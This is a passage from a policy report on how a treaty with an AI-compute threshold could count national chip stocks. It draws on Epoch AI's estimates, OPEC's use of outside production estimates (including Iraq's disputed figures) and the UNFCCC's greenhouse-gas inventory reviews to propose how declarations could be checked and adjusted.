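| Cluster list | Clusters found in public sources | 10–20% | Yes |

A list that covers 15% of the world's compute can give accurate national shares only if the other 85% is distributed similarly among countries. The United States has about 75% of the performance on the list. If it held 60% of the compute the list missed, its true share would be 62%, and if it held 80%, 79%. A threshold of 70% would fall between these two results.

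Epoch AI's data-centre hub has a different bias. It includes smaller sites abroad than in the United States to cover more countries, so adding up its entries by country would tend to understate the American share. It also concentrates on sites that opened in 2024 or later, so it would miss older hardware.

China's share ranges from 15% on the cluster list to just over 5% in the ownership data. Smuggled chips, which the ownership data leave out, explain part of the gap. The cluster list is also older, and Epoch AI finds that China's share has been falling.

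### Turning the data into national totals

To turn the ownership data into national totals, each company's chips would have to be divided by country, and the data-centre hub allows this only in part. Suppose the world total is 20 million H100-equivalents and one company owns 4 million, of which the hub locates 2.2 million in the United States and 200,000 in Ireland. The remaining 1.6 million, or 8% of the world total, could be anywhere. The secretariat could ask the company where they are. If the company refused to say, customs records and the size of its other known sites would at least narrow down the possibilities.

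For the owners that Epoch AI doesn't name, the secretariat would need sales by country from Nvidia and from the companies that assemble its servers. Invoice addresses aren't enough, because the buyer may be supplying a customer in another country. Around 20% of Nvidia's revenue over a year came from customers with headquarters in Taiwan, but Nvidia estimated that end customers in the United States and Europe accounted for 76% of its data-centre revenue from those customers.

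An estimate based on satellite data must also account for the sites that researchers haven't found, especially those below 100 megawatts. Biologists handle a similar problem by comparing two separate counts of the same animal population. Suppose one team finds 40 data centres in a country, another team finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's sites. If it also found half of all the sites, there are 60 in total, and the two teams together have missed 10.

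The method assumes that one team's chance of finding a site doesn't depend on whether the other team found it. In practice, both would easily find a famous campus and both could overlook a small one, so the estimate would usually be too low. Their results would be more independent if one team worked from grid connections and the other from satellite images. The method also estimates only the number of sites, so the secretariat would still have to estimate how many chips the missing ones contain.

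### Where estimators disagree

Estimates of Huawei's AI chip production in 2025 differ widely. The table uses figures collected by Epoch AI and counts each older 910B chip as 0.35 H100s and each 910C as 0.77. These weights are close to Epoch AI's own.

| Estimator | 910B | 910C | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm | 152,000 | 653,000 | about 560,000 |
| Epoch AI | 200,000 | 600,000 | about 530,000 |
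| Bernstein, an investment research firm | 350,000 | 350,000 | about 390,000 |
| US Commerce Department | 200,000 in total | | 70,000–150,000 |

SemiAnalysis and Bernstein differ by only 15% on the number of chips, but by much more on computing power because they split the chips differently between the two models. Epoch AI leaned towards SemiAnalysis's estimate for the 910C because SemiAnalysis's work was far more detailed.

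The Commerce Department's figure may cover only chips made entirely within China, but Huawei also used silicon from TSMC in Taiwan. If the figure includes chips with that silicon, China's compute would be at least 380,000 H100-equivalents lower than Epoch AI's estimate implies. That is almost a third of the roughly 1.2 million that China had bought legally or made itself by the end of 2025. A secretariat would have to find out what the Commerce Department had counted before using either figure.

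Estimates for American companies also differ. Omdia, a market research firm, estimated that Meta bought 224,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips in 2024. Meta had said at the start of that year that it planned to buy 340,000, but it never confirmed that it did. Epoch AI notes that Omdia's total for Nvidia was well below its own, perhaps because Omdia's covered only part of the year. Epoch AI therefore used Omdia's figures to compare customers and took the total from its own model.

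Satellite-based estimates also differ, even for the largest sites. According to *Data Centers 2026*, by datacenterrichness, Epoch AI expected Amazon's Indiana campus for Anthropic to be the first in the world to reach 1 gigawatt, while SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth.

The Federal Reserve figures on AI clusters come from Epoch AI's data and would repeat any mistake in it, so their agreement with that data does little to confirm it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* provides a more useful check. It calculates how much silicon, memory and packaging the estimated number of chips would require, and compares this with the estimated supply. If the chips needed more packaging than the factories could provide, the sales estimate would probably be too high. The check can't show which country received the chips.

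### Using the estimates as legal evidence

Analysts produce these figures for researchers and policymakers, who can tolerate errors that would matter in a treaty. Epoch AI warns that its work is no substitute for proprietary industry research, because it relies heavily on the publicly shared part of that research.

Epoch AI's main advantage is that it publishes its data and much of its code, so a government that disputes a result can change an assumption and run the model again. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that SemiAnalysis sells its data-centre model to companies and doesn't publish it. It also notes that Epoch AI's public method doesn't explain in detail how to analyse the satellite images. Outsiders also can't check the conversations with experts behind the split between TPU versions. A treaty could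 require estimators to give reviewers a written record of such evidence.

A nonprofit can still have financial ties to the companies it studies. Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's compute, and OpenAI paid for the creation of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics test for AI models. There is no sign that the payment affected the compute figures, but a government that disliked them could use it to challenge them. Estimators for a treaty should publish their funding and accept none for this work from chip companies, AI developers or individual governments.

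The estimators' nationality could cause similar objections. Most of those mentioned here are American or British, and China might not accept their figures for its own stock. The secretariat could pay a second team from another region to analyze the same raw data independently. Where the two teams disagreed, they would have to identify which assumption caused the difference.

A bigger practical weakness is that companies can stop publishing the numbers behind the estimates. To work out what Google paid Broadcom in 2024, Epoch AI subtracted the $987 million that Meta had spent there. Meta disclosed that amount only because Broadcom's chief executive sat on Meta's board. CoreWeave gave the number of its GPUs when it filed to go public, but for 2025 it reported only its power capacity each quarter. Negotiators who want to rely on such figures should ask the companies before the reference date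 to keep providing them.

New disclosures can also show that a certified share was wrong. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated, mainly from two large data centres, that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips. Amazon announced in February that it had 1.4 million, and Epoch AI corrected its figure in March. At 1.5 Trainium2 chips per H100, the correction removed about 730,000 H100-equivalents. Suppose a depositary had used the January figure to certify that ratifying states, including the United States, held 12 million of 20 million H100-equivalents, or exactly 60%. With the corrected figure, their share would have been 11.27 million of 19.27 million, or 58.5%.

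In January 2026, Epoch AI found that its Nvidia model was using higher prices for 2024 and 2025 than intended. Correcting the code raised the estimate of H100 and H200 shipments above the number Nvidia had apparently disclosed, so the researchers also raised their price assumptions, and the total hardly changed. This was a reasonable way to stay close to the best evidence, but Nvidia's statement is no longer a fully independent test of the model.

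The unit has also changed. Epoch AI's *Computing Capacity*, an older estimate of what companies own, compared chips by 16-bit speed instead of 8-bit speed. The secretariat should therefore save a dated copy of the data, code and conversion weights. It could then allow a fixed period, perhaps 90 days after the reference date, for companies and governments to submit corrections before anyone calculates the share for the certificate.

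## When outside estimates replace a state's own figures

A state may declare a stock of AI compute that outside analysts think is wrong, so the treaty has to specify which figure counts. The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) faces the same question when it checks whether members are keeping to their oil output quotas. It uses the average of several outside estimates, even when a member has reported its own figure.

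### How OPEC measures output

According to *OPEC Oil Production Data* (Mollet and Al Muhanna, 2018), a study from a research centre in Riyadh, OPEC's members have reason to overstate their output when they want a larger quota and to understate it when they are pumping more than their quota allows. Many governments also treat production as confidential and report nothing. OPEC's secretariat therefore relies on "secondary sources", companies and agencies that make their own estimates.

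In 2018 it used six: the price-reporting companies Platts and Argus, the news agency Energy Intelligence, the consultancy IHS Markit, the International Energy Agency (IEA) and the US Energy Information Administration (EIA). OPEC had deliberately picked different types of organisation. Their methods were nearly the same, though, because OPEC's members export almost all their oil by tanker:

production = exports + domestic consumption + change in stocks

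If a country exports 3.5 million barrels a day, uses 700,000 and puts 100,000 into storage, it produces 4.3 million. Analysts estimate exports, the easiest part, from port schedules and tanker signals. For the rest, they often depend on officials, who may say only "a bit more than last month". The secretariat then averages the sources' results.

OPEC's monthly report has one table of these averages and another of the figures members submit. In the members' table for January 2025, Iran's whole row was blank, and Gabon's was blank after 2023 (OPEC, 2025).

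### Iraq's disputed figures

In late 2016 OPEC was negotiating production cuts that would start from each member's October output, so a higher October figure would give a member a higher quota. Iraq, the second-largest producer, disputed the outside estimates and invited journalists to Baghdad to see its figures for each oil field. Its officials said Iraq would "not back down", according to S&P Global Platts' *OPEC October Output Surged to New Record of 33.54 Mil. Barrels* (2016). Platts had an interest in the dispute, since its estimates were among those Iraq rejected.

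OPEC's November report put Iraq's October output at 4.561 million barrels a day. Iraq then sent the secretariat a figure of 4.776 million, according to Caspian Barrel, an energy news site. On 30 November the members agreed to cut their total output by 1.2 million barrels a day to 32.5 million, according to an OPEC press release reprinted by SweetCrude Reports (2016).

The agreement set Iraq's starting point at the average of outside estimates, 4.56 million barrels a day, which Baghdad still called too low (Butt, 2017, *Iraq*). With an illustrative cut of 5%, using this figure instead of Iraq's own would lower the country's permitted output by about 204,000 barrels a day. Iraq did reduce its output, but Butt found it hard to tell from the official statistics by how much.

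Two years later, Iraq's own figures were below the outside average, as monthly data in Iraq Oil Report's *Iraq Oil and Financial Dataset 2018* show. They were above it again in October 2026, according to UA.News' *Iraq rejects OPEC+ assessment of its production capacity*, which gives both figures from OPEC's November report. The table gives figures in millions of barrels a day.

| October | Iraq's figure | Outside average | Difference | What Iraq stood to gain |
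|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 4.776 | 4.561 | +0.215 | A higher starting point for cuts |
| 2018 | 4.460 | 4.653 | −0.193 | Apparent compliance with its quota |
| 2026 | 4.888 | 4.491 | +0.397 | A higher assessment of its capacity |

Each time, Iraq's figures differ from outside estimates in the direction that suits Iraq. In 2026 its own figure put it 457,000 barrels a day over its quota of 4.431 million, compared with 60,000 on the average of outside estimates. Mollet and Al Muhanna also found strong signs of manipulation. From September 2017, Iraq's oil ministry reported 4.36 million barrels a day every month, with a single deviation of 2,000.

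The outside average could still have been wrong. Mollet and Al Muhanna point out that nobody can verify the sources' data, and that the sources' estimates of OPEC's total output differed by as much as 1.5 million barrels a day in 2016. Fakti.bg's *Iraq disputes OPEC+ assessment of its oil capacity* reports that the IEA put Iraq's output for October 2026 at 4.6 million barrels a day, which is higher than the average but much lower than Iraq's figure.

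### Changes to the list of sources

In 2022, OPEC+, the alliance of OPEC members with Russia and other producers, stopped counting the IEA's estimate towards the average. The IEA's *Statement about Oil Market Report data* gives no reason for the decision. The agency responded by making its monthly figures for OPEC+ production public.

In February 2025 a committee of OPEC+ ministers also removed the EIA and the consultancy Rystad Energy from OPEC's list of data sources, and added the data companies Kpler, OilX and ESAI. OPEC had used seven sources until then, by Sahafati's count, so the list grew to eight. The decision was unanimous, according to the energy newsletter MEES. OPEC's statement, reprinted by Euro-Petrole, attributes the change to "thorough analysis" by the secretariat but doesn't give the findings. An OPEC+ source told Reuters, in a story carried by BOE Report, that the EIA had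 not been providing data.

Removing a source that doesn't deliver is reasonable. But the committee's ministers represent countries whose output the sources estimate. They could remove a source for publishing unwelcome figures and give the same brief explanation.

### The capacity assessments of 2026

Quotas also depend on how much each country *could* produce, and members argued about that for years too. OPEC had already used consultants such as Wood Mackenzie and IHS to review capacity, according to Rigzone's *OPEC+ Again Faces Thorny Issue of How Much It Can Pump*. Angola left OPEC in 2024 after receiving a lower target than it asked for.

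In May 2025 the OPEC+ ministers told the secretariat to develop a new method for assessing members' production capacity, according to the text of their statement on Euro-Petrole. They approved the method on 30 November, and Argus Media's *Opec+ agrees mechanism to set new production baselines* (2025) describes how it works. Capacity means the average output that a country can reach within 90 days and sustain for a full year, allowing for planned maintenance. An American firm would assess most members between January and September 2026, and a non-American firm would assess Russia and Venezuela, which are under sanctions. Members could ask for a new assessment every year.

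For Iran, the secretariat would take the average of the outside production estimates for August to October 2026. (A page by the American firm DeGolyer and MacNaughton mentions "domestic figures" instead.) The average would measure Iran's production instead of its capacity, which can be much higher. It was probably a poor substitute in 2026, when Iran was at war. A treaty that used chip purchases for one state and installed chips for the rest would make a similar mistake.

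According to Business Today's *OPEC+ delays 2027 oil output decision as Iraq challenges production review*, the consultants put Iraq's capacity at 4.9 million barrels a day, and both Iraq and Kazakhstan considered their results too low. Iraq's oil minister wrote to OPEC that his country could reach 5.2 million. Earlier in the year, Iraq had threatened to leave OPEC if its figure was too low, then withdrew the threat, as Hindustan Times' *Iraq rejects OPEC review that puts oil production capacity below 5 million* reported. Other members had reason to take the threat seriously because the United Arab Emirates had just left.

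News reports disagree about what the ministers decided on 29 November 2026. Gulf News' *OPEC+ puts off contentious production capacity decision* reports that they postponed the new capacity levels. But OPEC's statement, as summarised in Hürriyet Daily News' *OPEC+ delays output decision amid shipping cost concerns*, endorsed the assessments as a reference for 2027 and postponed only the decision on production levels, to 6 June 2027 or earlier. It also gave countries that had asked for more talks with the consultants until the end of March. Libnanews' *OPEC+: the alliance approves the calculation basis, not the new quotas* reports that the statement did not include the national results or the names of those countries. The next day, according to Yeni Şafak's *Iraq denies plans to leave or suspend OPEC membership*, Iraq called its objection "purely technical" and denied that it planned to leave.

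It is unclear whether negotiators can still change a figure that the ministers have endorsed. The outside assessment gave governments a common starting point, but they still had to agree to use it.

### Choosing and averaging sources for a treaty

Negotiators for a compute treaty would do better to choose the estimators before the reference date, when nobody knows which states each estimator's figures will favour. They could put the list in an annex, name a reserve for each estimator, and allow removals only for stated reasons such as missing a deadline. The list should not change after the reference date.

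Every estimator would also have to follow the treaty's counting rules. OPEC doesn't count condensate, a very light liquid that often comes from gas fields, as crude oil. In 2016 the IEA began classifying the output of two large Nigerian fields as condensate, while Energy Intelligence still counted it as crude, so OPEC was averaging estimates of different things.

The choice between a mean and a median can decide whether the treaty takes effect. Suppose the ratifying states hold 12 million H100-equivalents, and three analysts estimate everyone else's stock at 6.0, 8.2 and 8.3 million.

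| Estimates used | Method | Other states' stock | Ratifying states' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | Mean | 7.5 million | 61.5% |
| All three | Median | 8.2 million | 59.4% |
| Without the lowest | Mean or median | 8.25 million | 59.3% |

With a threshold of 60%, the treaty takes effect only if the secretariat uses the mean of all three estimates. Someone could then block the treaty by getting the lowest estimate removed. Removing it would make almost no difference to the median. The median is therefore harder to manipulate, but it isn't necessarily more accurate. The two high estimates might be close together because both analysts used the same faulty source.

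A state should be able to respond to an estimate before it becomes final. OPEC's members can have their own production figures printed in the monthly report, but those figures don't change the average of outside estimates. A treaty could give each state, including those that have not ratified, a fixed period to submit site lists or company inventories, and require the estimators to reply in writing.

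### Why averaging works less well for chips

Oil analysts have several advantages. Tankers are large and follow known routes, and traders pay for fresh estimates because they need them every day. Many governments publish official figures about two months later, which analysts can check their estimates against. An error in one month's output doesn't automatically carry over to the next, whereas an error in a count of accumulated chips can persist for years.

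Even so, the oil estimates are not fully independent. Mollet and Al Muhanna found that many of the sources consult each other before they publish, and compared the result to an echo chamber. Many analysts also use the same ship-tracking signals, and their results depend on how they convert those signals into barrels, as the Reuters columnist Kemp has explained.

Far fewer analysts publish estimates of AI chips, and they borrow more from one another. Epoch AI, for example, uses others' estimates of Huawei's output. There is also no daily market in countries' chip stocks that could expose an error.

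Suppose a country has exactly 1 million H100-equivalents, and four analysts estimate its stock. In the first row below, all four take domestic chip production from the same report, whose figure is 250,000 too high. In the second row, each makes a separate estimate. The figures are in millions.

| | Analyst A | Analyst B | Analyst C | Analyst D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same production report | 1.19 | 1.23 | 1.28 | 1.30 | 1.25 |
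| Separate estimates | 1.25 | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The estimates in the first row agree closely, which makes them look reliable, but their average is 25% too high. Averaging cancels the analysts' individual mistakes and leaves the shared one untouched. Separate errors rarely cancel as neatly as in the second row, but they do tend to shrink. If each of *n* estimates has a typical error of *s*, and the correlation between any two errors is *r*, the typical error of the average is

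*s* × √((1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*) ÷ *n*)

A correlation of 0 means the estimates' errors are unrelated, and 1 means they are the same. With a typical error of 20%, the average of eight unrelated estimates has an error of about 7%. If the correlation is 0.7, the error is still about 17%, and adding more analysts can't reduce it below 16.7%. Nobody has measured the correlation for chip estimates, so 0.7 is only an illustration. But it suggests that one new estimate from different evidence, such as a company's inventory, would help more than five new estimates that all start from Epoch AI's data.

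An error that changes every country's estimate by the same proportion leaves each country's share of total compute correct, but an error in estimating Huawei's production distorts the shares, because most Huawei chips are in China.

### Which figure should prevail

The main argument for declarations is that governments can obtain better information than analysts can. A government could have required Amazon to supply its count of Trainium2 chips, which Epoch AI overestimated by about 1.1 million. States would also more readily accept a result based on their own numbers than one based on a foreign company's estimate. But a state's figures can change with its interests, as Iraq's record shows, and a state that has not ratified may declare nothing.

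Using outside estimates in place of a state's own figures removes most of the benefit of misreporting and measures every state by the same method. OPEC has done this successfully for oil production, but a government that dislikes the result can leave, as Angola did, and a state could likewise refuse to ratify a compute treaty. The uncertainty in chip estimates can also be larger than the differences Iraq disputed. The largest difference in the Iraqi table is about 9% of the outside figure, while Epoch AI's range for Google's stock of its own chips spans more than a third of the central estimate.

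A middle rule would accept a state's declaration unless it differed from the outside estimate by more than a set amount, which would trigger a review. This seems the best choice for compute, because it usually relies on the state's own figure, which is better informed, and still deters large misstatements. The limit should be set in H100-equivalents, not as a percentage. If a small state declares 30,000 and analysts estimate 20,000, the difference is 50% but hardly affects the world total. A large state that declares 2.4 million against an estimate of 2 million differs by only 20%, but those 400,000 H100-equivalents could decide whether the treaty enters into force.

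Suppose reviewers examine a state's declaration only when it differs from the outside estimate by more than 100,000 units, or 0.5% of a world total of 20 million. The United States and China would probably exceed this limit even with honest declarations, because estimates of their stocks are too uncertain, so in practice reviewers would examine every large holder. Smaller states could exploit the limit by overstating their stocks slightly. If the ratifying states really held 11.5 million units, or 57.5% of the world total, and ten of them each overstated their stocks by 90,000, their combined share would appear to be 59.3% without any review. The treaty would also need a limit on the combined difference for all ratifying states.

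A rule for replacing a state's figures with an outside estimate would also need a deadline. OPEC+ planned to finish its capacity assessments by September 2026 and then extended the talks by six months. A state that wanted to stop a compute treaty from taking effect could keep asking for more talks. If the outside estimate applied automatically after, say, 60 days, asking for more time would no longer delay the result.

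## Reviewing national declarations: the greenhouse gas inventories

When a declaration differs too much from an outside estimate, someone has to examine it and decide what to do if a figure is faulty. Governments have long done this with greenhouse gas inventories, in which states calculate their own emissions. Under the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), experts from other countries have reviewed developed countries' inventories since the early 2000s. The Kyoto Protocol, adopted under the convention in 1997, allowed reviewers to replace a faulty figure with a deliberately cautious one. The Paris Agreement of 2015 extended reviews to nearly all countries but doesn't let reviewers change a state's figures.

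### What an inventory contains

Most emissions come from too many sources to measure directly, so governments calculate them:

emissions = activity data × emission factor

Activity data show how much of an activity took place, such as the tonnes of coal a country burned. The emission factor is the amount of gas each unit releases. If a country burns 10 million tonnes of coal and each tonne releases 2.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide, its coal emissions are 24 million tonnes. A compute declaration is calculated the same way, with the number of chips in place of the tonnes of coal and the H100 weight in place of the emission factor.

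Inventories also need a common unit. Under the Paris rules, a tonne of methane counts as 28 tonnes of carbon dioxide. UNFCCC's *Methodological issues relating to the enhanced transparency framework for action and support* (2021), a draft of the decision on Paris reporting, takes these weights from a single table by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body. The IPCC also publishes the calculation methods and default emission factors.

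States enter their results in common tables and explain their methods and data sources in a separate document. Where a table has no figure, they enter a code so that reviewers don't mistake the gap for zero. "NE" means the state didn't estimate emissions from that source, and "IE" means it included the figure elsewhere.

Each state also gives the uncertainty of its total, generally between 3% and 8%. Developed countries report every year back to 1990 in each annual submission. They recalculate past years when their data or methods improve, because otherwise a change of method could look like a change in emissions.

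### How an expert review works

For example, developed countries had to submit their 2010 figures by 15 April 2012. The UNFCCC secretariat first checks that a submission is complete and compares its figures across years and countries. A team led by two of its members then reviews the submission. The team has a generalist and specialists in energy, industry, agriculture, land use and waste.

Reviewers sign an agreement that covers conflicts of interest and confidential data. A draft decision on Kyoto reviews also instructed the UNFCCC secretariat not to give a state the same lead reviewers twice in a row, so that each inventory would get a fresh look.

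*Did the UNFCCC review process improve the national GHG inventory submissions?*, a paper by one of the lead reviewers, describes the two main formats and estimates the work involved.

| | In-country review | Centralised review |
|---|---|---|
| Place | The state under review | UNFCCC offices in Bonn |
| States reviewed together | 1 | 3 to 5 |
| Experts for each role | 1 | Usually 2 |
| Working days per state | About 150 | About 83 |

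Reviewing some 40 countries took about 4,000 working days a year, including those of the secretariat's staff. This estimate is rough because it comes from a survey that 46 of about 200 people answered. Desk reviews, in which experts work from home, are rare.

Only about a fifth of the reviews between 2009 and 2014 took place in the country under review. Reviewers can recommend a visit when documents aren't enough. According to IISD, a Canadian research institute, the team that examined Belarus's inventory asked for a visit next time because of difficulties that both the team and the government had described.

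Reviewers read the inventory in advance and send questions. They then work together for six days, from Monday to Saturday, while the state's experts answer further questions. By the end of the week they have a first draft that lists the problems. Under the Kyoto Protocol, UNFCCC rules set a deadline for each of the next steps:

| Step | Time allowed | Latest date for a 15 April submission |
|---|---|---|
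| Reviewers send the state a list of problems | 25 weeks from the due date | 7 October |
| The state replies and may revise its figures | 6 weeks | 18 November |
| Reviewers send a draft report with any adjustments | 8 weeks | 13 January |
| The state comments and accepts or rejects the adjustments | 4 weeks | 10 February |

The team then finishes its report, and the secretariat publishes it. The steps take up to 43 weeks, and at recent growth rates the world's AI compute would more than double in that time.

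It is hard to show that this work made the inventories more accurate. The lead reviewer's paper compared five successive estimates of 2008 emissions, excluding land use. Most changes to individual sectors' figures were smaller than 3%, with about as many increases as decreases, and they were generally within the uncertainty states had reported. But the comparison can't show how much governments would have misreported if they hadn't expected a review.

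For land use, however, Australia, Germany and three other countries reported in some submissions that their land had released greenhouse gases in 2008, and in others that it had absorbed them. Successive review teams accepted these changes, and the paper suggests that the IPCC's guidance was unclear. Reviewers of chip declarations would have the same trouble if the counting rules allowed more than one reading.

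### Kyoto's cautious adjustments

Kyoto reviewers could adjust a figure if it was missing, if the state hadn't followed the IPCC's methods, or if the state hadn't explained it well enough for anyone to check. They first had to give the state a chance to correct the problem, and then could change only the faulty part of the calculation. For example, if the coal statistics were sound but the emission factor wasn't, they replaced only the factor.

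The UNFCCC rules ranked the methods for finding a replacement. Reviewers normally started with the IPCC's simplest method and its default factors. If they lacked the data for that, they could extend the state's earlier figures, either alone or using a related quantity such as population. The next options were to infer one gas from another or to use an average from similar countries. Reviewers were not supposed to spend much time searching for national data that the state hadn't provided.

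Reviewers then multiplied the replacement estimate by a "conservativeness factor", which lowered estimates for the base year and raised those for the years when the limit applied. A state's emissions in its base year, usually 1990, determined how much it could emit later, so it could gain by overstating them. From 2008 to 2012, when the limit applied, it could gain by understating its emissions.

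| Uncertainty of the figure | Factor for the base year | Factor for 2008–2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 0.98 | 1.02 |
| 10–30% | 0.94 | 1.06 |
| 30–50% | 0.89 | 1.12 |
| 50–100% | 0.82 | 1.21 |
| Over 100% | 0.73 | 1.37 |

The factors correspond to the 25th and 75th percentiles of the likely range. The true value therefore has roughly a three-in-four chance of being above the adjusted figure in the base year, and the same chance of being below it in later years.

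Suppose a state has 500,000 hectares of rice fields, which release methane, and reports 150 kilograms of methane per hectare for 2010, or 75,000 tonnes in total. Reviewers find no support for the 150 kilograms and replace it with a default of 200. They then multiply the default by 1.12, the factor for rice, to get 224 kilograms per hectare, or 112,000 tonnes in total. If the state had instead made an unsupported claim of 250 kilograms per hectare for the base year, they would have multiplied the same default by 0.89 and used 178 kilograms. The area and emission rates are invented, but both factors are the real ones for rice.

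Reviewers could adjust a figure only to the state's disadvantage. If they found that a state had overstated its 2010 emissions, they left the higher figure in place. A state that disagreed with an adjustment could take the matter to the protocol's Compliance Committee.

### The review that set emissions allowances

The first review was the most consequential. Each state with a Kyoto target had to submit an initial report by 1 January 2007 or within a year of the protocol taking effect for it, whichever was later. Under rules adopted by UNFCCC members, reviewers checked the report, and the state and the Compliance Committee had to settle any dispute over adjustments before the accounting could go ahead.

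A state's allowance for 2008 to 2012 was its base-year emissions multiplied by its target and by five, the number of years. With base-year emissions of 100 million tonnes and the European Union's target of 92%, a state could emit 460 million tonnes over the period. If reviewers lowered the base-year figure by 1 million tonnes, the allowance fell by 4.6 million tonnes.

An adjustment to the base-year figure was permanent once the allowance was set. For later years, a state could still submit a better estimate, up to and including with its inventory for 2012, and that estimate replaced the adjustment if reviewers accepted it. A figure that decides whether a treaty takes effect is more like the base-year figure, because states will already have acted on it. A state should therefore be able to correct its compute declaration before the certificate is issued. The treaty would need an interim panel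 to hear disputes, since its permanent bodies wouldn't exist yet.

The initial reviews determined how much each state could emit under the Kyoto Protocol. They played no part in the protocol's entry into force in 2005, because they took place afterwards. The Paris Agreement's emissions threshold didn't depend on a new review either, because the secretariat used a table of figures that states had already reported.

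### The Paris Agreement's lighter review

Under the Paris Agreement, states submit a transparency report every two years on their inventory and their progress towards their climate targets. Developing countries can use simpler rules where they lack capacity. UNFCCC's *Second Biennial Transparency Reports* notes that the least developed countries and small island states may report at their own discretion.

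The agreement requires the review to be "non-intrusive" and "non-punitive". The GHG Management Institute, a nonprofit that trains inventory experts, compares the UNFCCC's technical reviewers to compliance inspectors, but the reviewers can only make recommendations. If a state leaves out its inventory tables altogether, the review team should recommend that it submit them, according to the UNFCCC's *Conclusions from the 3rd meeting of lead reviewers of biennial transparency reports* (2026). Some states' targets apply only under certain conditions, such as foreign funding, and reviewers let the state judge whether those conditions have been met.

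SunStar's *PH, UN experts work together to strengthen climate transparency and action* covers the Philippines' first review, which was fairly typical. Six experts from Türkiye, India and Australia spent five days questioning the government, including the energy, transport and agriculture departments and the national statistics office. Philippine officials described the review mainly as a chance to learn.

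The first reports were due by the end of 2024. By 30 September 2025, states had submitted 110 and experts had completed 40 reviews, but the secretariat had published only 11 review reports, according to UNFCCC's *BTR review newsletter* (2025). UNFCCC's *Draft text* (2026), prepared for the November climate conference in Antalya, counts 140 first reports and 112 reviews. About 50 of the roughly 190 states in the agreement had therefore still not reported nearly two years after the deadline.

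Visits are now much more common than they were under Kyoto. According to EnviroNews Nigeria's *Technical reviews advance climate transparency, reporting capacity*, 25 of the 29 reviews in the first half of 2025 were in-country, and all 29 together involved 225 experts, or nearly eight per review.

Reviews also become less consistent as they cover more countries. Review teams have differed in how they judge progress towards national targets, and the lead reviewers agreed on new guidance in May 2026, according to the UNFCCC's *Lead reviewers strengthen guidance for transparency report reviews* (2026). A separate committee can consider "significant and persistent inconsistencies" in a state's reporting, but only with that state's consent. In May, the committee was still working out what that phrase means.

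A compute treaty needs one usable figure from each state, and there wouldn't be time for reports to improve over several rounds. The Kyoto review is therefore the better model for the power to correct figures. The Paris review shows how much harder reviewing becomes when nearly every country takes part.

### How reviewers see confidential data

Some inventory figures would reveal a company's output or a military activity. States can combine such figures with others in the public tables. They can also let reviewers see the details under the UNFCCC's 2003 *Code of practice for the treatment of confidential information*. The state has to say which information is confidential and give the legal basis for keeping it so. It then sends the material separately, on paper, and the secretariat keeps it in a locked place. Reviewers with a known conflict of interest don't get access, and the others must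 keep the information secret even after they leave the team.

During a visit, the state can keep possession of the documents and show them to reviewers under its supervision. Reviewers leave confidential information out of their reports.

UNFCCC's *Information sensitivity, classification and handling procedures* (2025) updates the code for the Paris Agreement. States can now send files through an encrypted system. Only people who need a file for their work can open it, they lose access when the review ends, and they may not keep copies. The secretariat keeps a register of the kinds of confidential information it has received. If a reviewer breaks the rules during a review, access to further information from the state stops at once.

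Supervised viewing would suit chip inventories well, because competitors and foreign militaries would value a list of sites and their exact hardware. But under the Paris code, reviewers can only ask to see confidential data, and the state may refuse. A compute treaty should let the state choose how to show its records, but any chips it won't document should count as unverified.

### What reviewers of a compute declaration would check

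Reviewers would begin with the site-by-site declaration and a document explaining how the government found its sites. For each large site, they would then ask for records that someone outside the government may also hold:

| Record | What it helps to establish | Who else may have a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Serial numbers of accelerators | Number and model of chips | Chipmaker |
| Delivery notes and invoices | When the chips arrived | Server supplier |
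| Test logs | Whether they could run by the reference date | Installer |
| Resale and disposal records | Which chips have left | Buyer or recycler |
| Electricity meter readings | Whether the site used a plausible amount of power | Grid company |

Emissions accounting has no equivalent of a chip's serial number, because one tonne of carbon dioxide is the same as another. Reviewers could use serial numbers to spot a chip that two states had both declared, or one that an operator had moved between sites to show twice.

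They couldn't check every server, but a random sample would go a long way. If a share *f* of the declared servers doesn't exist, the chance that a sample of *n* servers misses the problem is about

(1 − *f*)ⁿ

Site A in the earlier sample declaration has 60,000 chips, which would fill 7,500 eight-chip servers. If 5% of those servers were missing, a check of 60 would find at least one missing server about 95% of the time. If only 1% were missing, reviewers would need to check about 300 to have the same chance of finding one.

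Reviewers should check the list against the building in both directions. Picking servers from the list and looking for them in the building reveals overstatement. To find undeclared chips, reviewers have to pick racks in the building and look for them on the list.

A visit months after the reference date shows only what is in the building on the day of the visit. Reviewers would have to use the test logs and delivery notes to work out what was there on the reference date. Electricity readings are useful because they are already dated.

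Site A needs about 120 megawatts for its servers. If they run at 60% to 80% of capacity, and cooling and other equipment add 20%, the site would use between 64,000 and 86,000 megawatt-hours in December. A reading of 120,000 would suggest that it contains hardware the state hasn't declared, though this could be ordinary servers. A reading of 40,000 would suggest missing or idle chips. Idle chips still count if they can run, so reviewers would have to look inside before lowering the figure.

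Reviewers could concentrate their visits on the states with the most hardware. If they visited 20 of these states and examined another 30 centrally, the reviews would take about 5,500 working days at the UNFCCC's rates, or a year's work for 25 people. Chip reviews might take less time because they cover a single date and fewer subjects, but counting servers at several sites would add time.

### Which way an adjustment should lean

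Kyoto's adjustments always went against the state under review. For a treaty's threshold, the cautious direction depends on whether it is worse for the treaty to take effect too early or too late. If it takes effect too early, it binds states that agreed only on condition that enough others joined. If it takes effect too late, the ratifying states can usually submit new figures and try again. The delay seems easier to repair, so a cautious adjustment would use a low estimate for states that have ratified and a high one for those that haven't.

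Suppose a ratifying state declares 500,000 H100-equivalents but can document only 400,000. Electricity readings suggest that the undocumented remainder is about 80,000 rather than 100,000, with an uncertainty of about 40%. Reviewers using Kyoto's factor of 0.89 would count about 71,000 of these, for a total of 471,000.

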